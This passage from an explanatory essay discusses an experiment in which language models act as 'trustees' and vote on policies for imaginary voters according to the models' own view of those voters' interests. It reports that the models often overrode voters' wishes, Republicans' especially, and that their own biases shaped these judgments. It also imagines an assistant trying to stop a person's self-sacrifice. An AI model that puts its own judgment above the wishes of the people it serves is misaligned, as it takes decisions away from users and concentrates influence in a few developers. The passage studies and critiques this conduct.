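If an assistant acted this way, it would often vote against Republicans' wishes for their own good, while Democrats would rarely notice a difference. On the consensus subjects, the same change raised agreement with the experts from 68 to 87 per cent for Republicans and from 79 to 88 per cent for people on low incomes.

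Some of the change on contested proposals might be correct. Several of the proposals would give people healthcare, housing or a pension, and someone on a low income might well benefit from these even if they would vote against them. The models' defaults tended to be liberal, but the fall among Democrats suggests that the trustees weren't simply repeating those defaults. Still, the researchers had no independent measure of anyone's interests, so they couldn't tell a good estimate from a political bias.

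Voting is also an odd test of self-interest, because many people vote for what they think is right. Suppose a wealthy voter supports higher taxes that will cost her money for thirty years. A trustee that considers only her own welfare might vote against them. An assistant makes the same mistake when it tries to stop Parfit from giving his life to save several others. The voter's aim is about other people, so facts about her future income can't show that she is wrong to have it.

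The results are also limited because the voters are imaginary. They never voted, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly. They have no later years in which a policy could help or harm them, and they can't object to a trustee's decision or come to agree with it. A language model wrote their biographies, so the predicted gap between Republicans and Democrats may partly reflect what language models associate with those labels. The experiment is best read as evidence that the models' own opinions strongly influence their guesses about what is good for someone in the long run when the person hasn't told them.

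All four models are old now. A more capable model might make better estimates, but its own biases may still influence them. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o showed bigger gaps between delegate and trustee votes than the smaller models from the same companies. Fulay and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at representing different people as delegates, but may also have stronger biases of their own.

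They warn that if many assistants became trustees, a few companies would gain great influence over people's decisions, and those decisions might become more alike. Pettigrew raises a similar objection to governments that nudge people towards new values. They also think developers should at least tell users when an assistant is using its own judgement about their interests.

In OpenAI's resignation example, the assistant gets the long-term goal from the user instead of guessing it, which suggests a way to reduce the problem. Researchers could test this approach by asking people to score the likely effects of a decision on their own lives and choose how much each period should count. The model would do only the arithmetic. Comparing the result with the model's own estimate would show how much the model's guesses had affected that estimate.
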